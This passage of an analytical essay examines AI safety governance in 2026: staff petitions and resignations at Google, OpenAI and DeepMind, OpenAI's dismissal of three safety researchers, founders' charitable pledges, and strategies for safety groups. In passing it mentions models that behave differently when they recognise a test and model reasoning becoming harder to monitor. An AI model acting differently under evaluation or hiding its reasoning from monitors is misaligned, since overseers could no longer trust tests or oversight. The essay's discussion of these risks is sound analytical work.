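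Profit-seeking companies employ people who would welcome advice from safety-focused institutions. Of the 20 signatories listed first on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July petition for tools to slow AI development, eight work at Anthropic, four at OpenAI or its Foundation, and seven at Google or Meta, including Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. None works at SpaceX. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the petition, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026). But Mark Zuckerberg opposed it the day it was released and called talk of AI doom and centralised regulation the more dangerous idea, according to Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026). A safety group could therefore convince Meta's chief scientist and still fail to change what Meta does.

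The influence of published research depends less on companies' goodwill. A technique that makes a model more predictable also makes it a better product, so even a company that cares only about profit has a reason to use it. The 2024 Effective Altruism Forum essay, which dismisses corporate structures and safety policies, makes an exception for technical safety work on these grounds. The exception doesn't cover research whose recommendations would require a company to give something up. If a design that humans can't monitor turns out to be cheaper or more capable, companies will have little commercial reason to heed a paper warning against it.

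Safety-focused institutions can argue publicly without a company's cooperation, but the best evidence often comes from employees, whose contracts can keep them quiet. In 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind said confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. DeepMind's researchers had a stricter contract, which barred them for life from criticising the company.

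Critics also have one fewer legal argument against a company that has never been a charity. Fortune describes an open letter that opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan by appealing to a legal duty to the public, which SpaceX's directors don't have.

### Will staff leverage run out?

Dempsey, the investor who said the safety movement had twelve months left, thinks the people who build the models are the last real constraint on the labs. A threat to resign works only if the resignation would cause a problem the company can't easily solve, so he expects researchers to lose this leverage as AI learns to do their work. He guesses that safety researchers will stay scarce for only 12 to 18 months. He doubts that AI can take over safety research completely, because some models already behave differently when they recognise a test. But a company might still decide it needs far fewer people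 to check its models. Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak* applies the argument to AI researchers in general, who would be the first to lose their leverage if they automated their own jobs.

One reader of Dempsey's essay argued that safety researchers never had leverage of their own, since companies might fund safety work mainly to please the star researchers who make models more capable. In that case the leverage would last only until AI could replace those researchers, and someone would need to have solved the safety problem by then. A second reader doubted that human safety research would still matter once AI could do such complex work by itself. Another complained that the essay didn't justify the figure of twelve months.

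The point about star researchers is the most important, because it changes both the deadline and who has to object. An employer may lose very little if only its safety team resigns, but a team that has persuaded the people training the next model is much harder to ignore. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's model development, which suggests that automation is well under way, but speeding up researchers is different from replacing them. As long as a few people still have to direct large numbers of AI agents, each of them may be harder to replace than before.

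### What staff pressure has achieved

The record so far doesn't fit the idea that scarce workers get what they want.

| Date and company | What staff wanted | What they did | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, Google | An end to military work on drone images | Objected internally and publicly | Google did not renew the work; Amazon and Microsoft took it over |
| November 2023, OpenAI | Sam Altman's return | About 700 of 770 threatened to leave for Microsoft | The board reinstated him within days |
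| February 2026, Google and OpenAI | No use of their models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing | Nearly 900 signed a letter | OpenAI accepted all lawful military use but said it kept similar limits |
| April 2026, Google | No classified military work | More than 600 signed a letter | Google signed the deal |
| October 2026, Google DeepMind | Human oversight of military AI | A researcher resigned in public | Google began revising its ban on criticism |

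In the February letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", Google and OpenAI employees asked their companies' leaders to back the limits that Anthropic was defending against the Pentagon. Engadget reported more than 450 early signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, in *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that the total reached nearly 900. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

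The day after employees began signing the letter, Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits. In Axios's *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), a source said that OpenAI wanted researchers with security clearances to track how the military used its models, and wanted to keep the models in the cloud and out of weapons. The letter may have encouraged OpenAI to ask for safeguards, but OpenAI still signed its own deal within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the agreement.

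Google's staff had no more success. In late April, hundreds of its AI researchers asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified defence work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). CXM's *What Google DeepMind's Union Vote Tells Us About Leadership* reports that more than 600 people signed, including directors and vice-presidents, and that Google signed an agreement anyway, for "any lawful governmental purpose". EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks.

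Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had tried a more targeted approach. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he reasons that Pichai might listen if a few people who were hard to replace were ready to leave, and that Jeff Dean alone might be enough. Turner had lunch with Dean, wrote to the chief executive and drafted an oversight framework, which experts in military and surveillance law reviewed. Google signed the deal without evaluating the framework, and he left. Researchers who are hard to replace have leverage only if they are willing to use it, and the most valuable ones often want other things from the company.

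The 2023 revolt at OpenAI worked because nearly everyone joined it and Microsoft was ready to hire them all. The 2026 letters contained no comparable threat. Google's retreat in 2018 shows that staff can sometimes get an ordinary company to change a decision, but Google could give up that work then without provoking the government. In 2026, it had just seen the Pentagon punish Anthropic for refusing.

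OpenAI's mission structure didn't help its staff in this dispute, since both companies took the work. But mission-driven labs help dissenters at other companies by giving them another place to do frontier research. A researcher who leaves Google on principle, for example, can currently join Anthropic. If every leading developer were an ordinary company, resigning on principle could mean giving up frontier research, and employers would have less reason to take threats to resign seriously.

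Dempsey called the February letter a high-water mark and predicted that nobody would organise a petition across companies about a technical safety question. *Pacing the Frontier* came close to being such a petition five months later, and Korbak and colleagues say that 394 OpenAI employees signed it. But it asked the US government to act and didn't require the signatories' employers to give up anything immediately.

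Some DeepMind staff now want more than petitions. In November two unions asked a British government body to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). They would represent roughly 1,000 to 1,200 people. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Management answers that the unions could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. British law partly supports that answer, because compulsory recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays. A recognised union could still call a strike over those matters, and a company might agree to discuss other matters too in order to avoid one.

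### Closed teams and dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team. Leike, who went to Anthropic, said his researchers had struggled to get enough computing power. That October OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI.

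OpenAI closed both safety teams while the nonprofit still fully controlled the business, a year before the restructuring. A mission structure that puts a board in control of a company doesn't give safety teams any power over their own budgets. OpenAI kept doing safety research after the closures, so they aren't evidence that it stopped caring about safety.

OpenAI's dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni, which The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026, are harder to interpret. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It later said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

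Each researcher gives a different account:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him, without putting it in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job and that he tried to follow policies that were still changing.
- Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she reported it within minutes.
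- Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing material for his work on monitoring, and kept his managers informed. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

They also deny leaking a story to The Information about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make its reasoning harder to monitor. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers have good reason to describe their own conduct favourably. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, even if they work on safety. But if the rules were as unsettled as Korbak says, a sudden dismissal would lead his former colleagues to avoid outside evaluators altogether.

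The three worried in their letter that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. That has not happened, and in November OpenAI signed an agreement with METR and three other assessors. The three also feared that colleagues would now keep quiet, which is harder to check because there is no public record of warnings that employees decide not to give.

The three could address their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, though the committee doesn't have to tell anyone what it did with the letter. Researchers dismissed by SpaceX would have no such body to write to.

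### Gifts from the companies and their founders

Safety groups may soon have far more money, and much of it will come from the companies they judge. Anthropic has pledged stock to a public benefit fund, and its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Each founder's stake is worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, so their pledges total about $112 billion.

Even a small part of that money would transform the field. One of the largest AI safety grant-makers might give away around $180 million a year. If the founders' charities paid out 5% of $112 billion each year and just 3% of that went to AI safety, the field would get about $170 million more a year. However, the founders have only pledged the money so far, and they could give it to other causes.

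The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to health programmes, disease research and AI resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI, according to Bloomberg Government. At its 2025 pace of about $41 million a year, the Foundation would take some 600 years to give that much, so it will have to become a very different organisation to keep its promise. Safety groups will also compete for the money with medical research, where results are much easier to show.

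The best argument for taking the money is that underfunded evaluators are easy to ignore. A nonprofit that can pay competitive salaries can hire people who understand frontier models, and can afford to walk away from a developer that restricts its access. METR can already assess Anthropic without charging it a fee, and gifts from several founders could help other groups do the same. This kind of dependence is also not new, since the field's largest grant-maker, Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic.

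Funding can affect a grantee's judgement even if nobody threatens to withdraw it. A charity that holds Anthropic shares has more to give when the share price rises, so its grantees benefit when Anthropic releases a successful model on time. The OpenAI Foundation has the same problem. Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg point out in Bloomberg Government that the 2025 restructuring aligned the nonprofit's interests with investors', because both now gain when the company makes money. The people who decide on grants may also have close ties to the company. For example, Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads the Foundation's work on AI resilience.

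Donors could reduce the dependence by transferring shares outright to independent charities, which would sell them quickly and make grants that last many years. A group with ten years of funding can publish a harsh report without worrying about next year's budget. The arrangements so far look less independent, since Dario Amodei can vote the Anthropic shares held by at least two charities.

These gifts would also be least reliable when safety groups needed them most. If SpaceX or Google overtook Anthropic, Anthropic's shares would probably fall, and the pledges would lose value. Outside research on the new leader would then depend on fortunes made at the company it had overtaken. Conversion or erosion might instead raise the value of the pledges, because a more commercial Anthropic could be worth more. Safety groups would then have plenty of money, but most of it would come from companies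 that no longer put safety first.

### What safety groups could do

Researchers who stay inside the labs see new dangers first and have the compute to study them. Korbak worked on why Astra models had become harder to monitor, a question an outsider might not have known to ask. People who stay can also influence hundreds of small decisions that never reach a board. This applies at Google and Meta too, especially to technical work that improves the product. Staying is much less effective for stopping a valuable contract, as Turner found. Senior researchers may be saving their influence for a more important fight, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether they have any.

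Researchers who resign can speak freely, and the company loses someone it may struggle to replace. According to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Sofia Liguori resigned from DeepMind over its military contracts and published the clause that barred researchers from criticising the company for life. Within weeks, Steinhorn reports, Google was looking to amend the clause. The military contracts, however, stayed in place. Brookings' *Researchers united* adds that others, often with similar ideas, replace those who resign, and suggests that researchers would have more power if they organised.

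Some people who leave a lab start a new one. *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, an April Fools' post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mocks this idea by presenting it as completely new. The imaginary lab has a nonprofit board that can fire the chief executive, a large technology company supplying its compute, and a safety policy with some "wiggle room" in case the race gets too competitive. The serious argument for a new lab is that Anthropic reached the front and scores best on safety. But it also became another competitor, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, more competitors usually make a disaster more likely.

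The 2024 Forum essay recommends treating the labs as ordinary corporate lobbyists. In most industries, nobody expects a company's policy staff to propose rules that would hurt its profits, or thinks that leaving a charity for a lobbying team helps the charity's cause. The essay argues that AI labs get less scrutiny because their policy staff come from the safety movement, and that a law based on a company's own safety policy starts from the options the company likes. Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026, which critics judged weaker than the bills already in Congress, supports this view. Scepticism also works equally well whether mission-driven labs or profit-seeking companies lead. However, evaluators need a lab's cooperation to see inside it, and a lab has less reason to give access to people who treat it as an adversary.

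People could also found companies that sell safety products, such as tools that monitor AI agents or block attacks. Supporters compare this with card fraud, which payment processors and card networks work to prevent alongside banks. A business can buy protection against a Grok or Gemini agent without asking SpaceX or Google to change anything. Founders learn quickly from sales whether a product is useful, venture capital is far more plentiful than grants, and a government can require a safeguard more easily once companies can buy it. Sceptics reply that safety companies tend to drift toward whatever sells, and supporters answer that there are too few examples to call this a pattern. A more basic limit is that these products protect customers from models already on the market but do nothing about a dangerous model that a developer is still using only for its own research.

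Working through government is the only strategy that could bind a company whose leaders, staff and customers were all indifferent to safety. Some people inside the labs also want government oversight. According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Hassabis has proposed a standards body for frontier AI within the US government, modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. Safety groups could contribute a lot to such a body, because the government's own testing centre is short of staff and compute. Their influence would then depend on officials needing their expertise rather than on a developer's goodwill. It would help to start while mission-driven labs still lead, since their researchers know what inspectors should look for and some are still willing to tell them.
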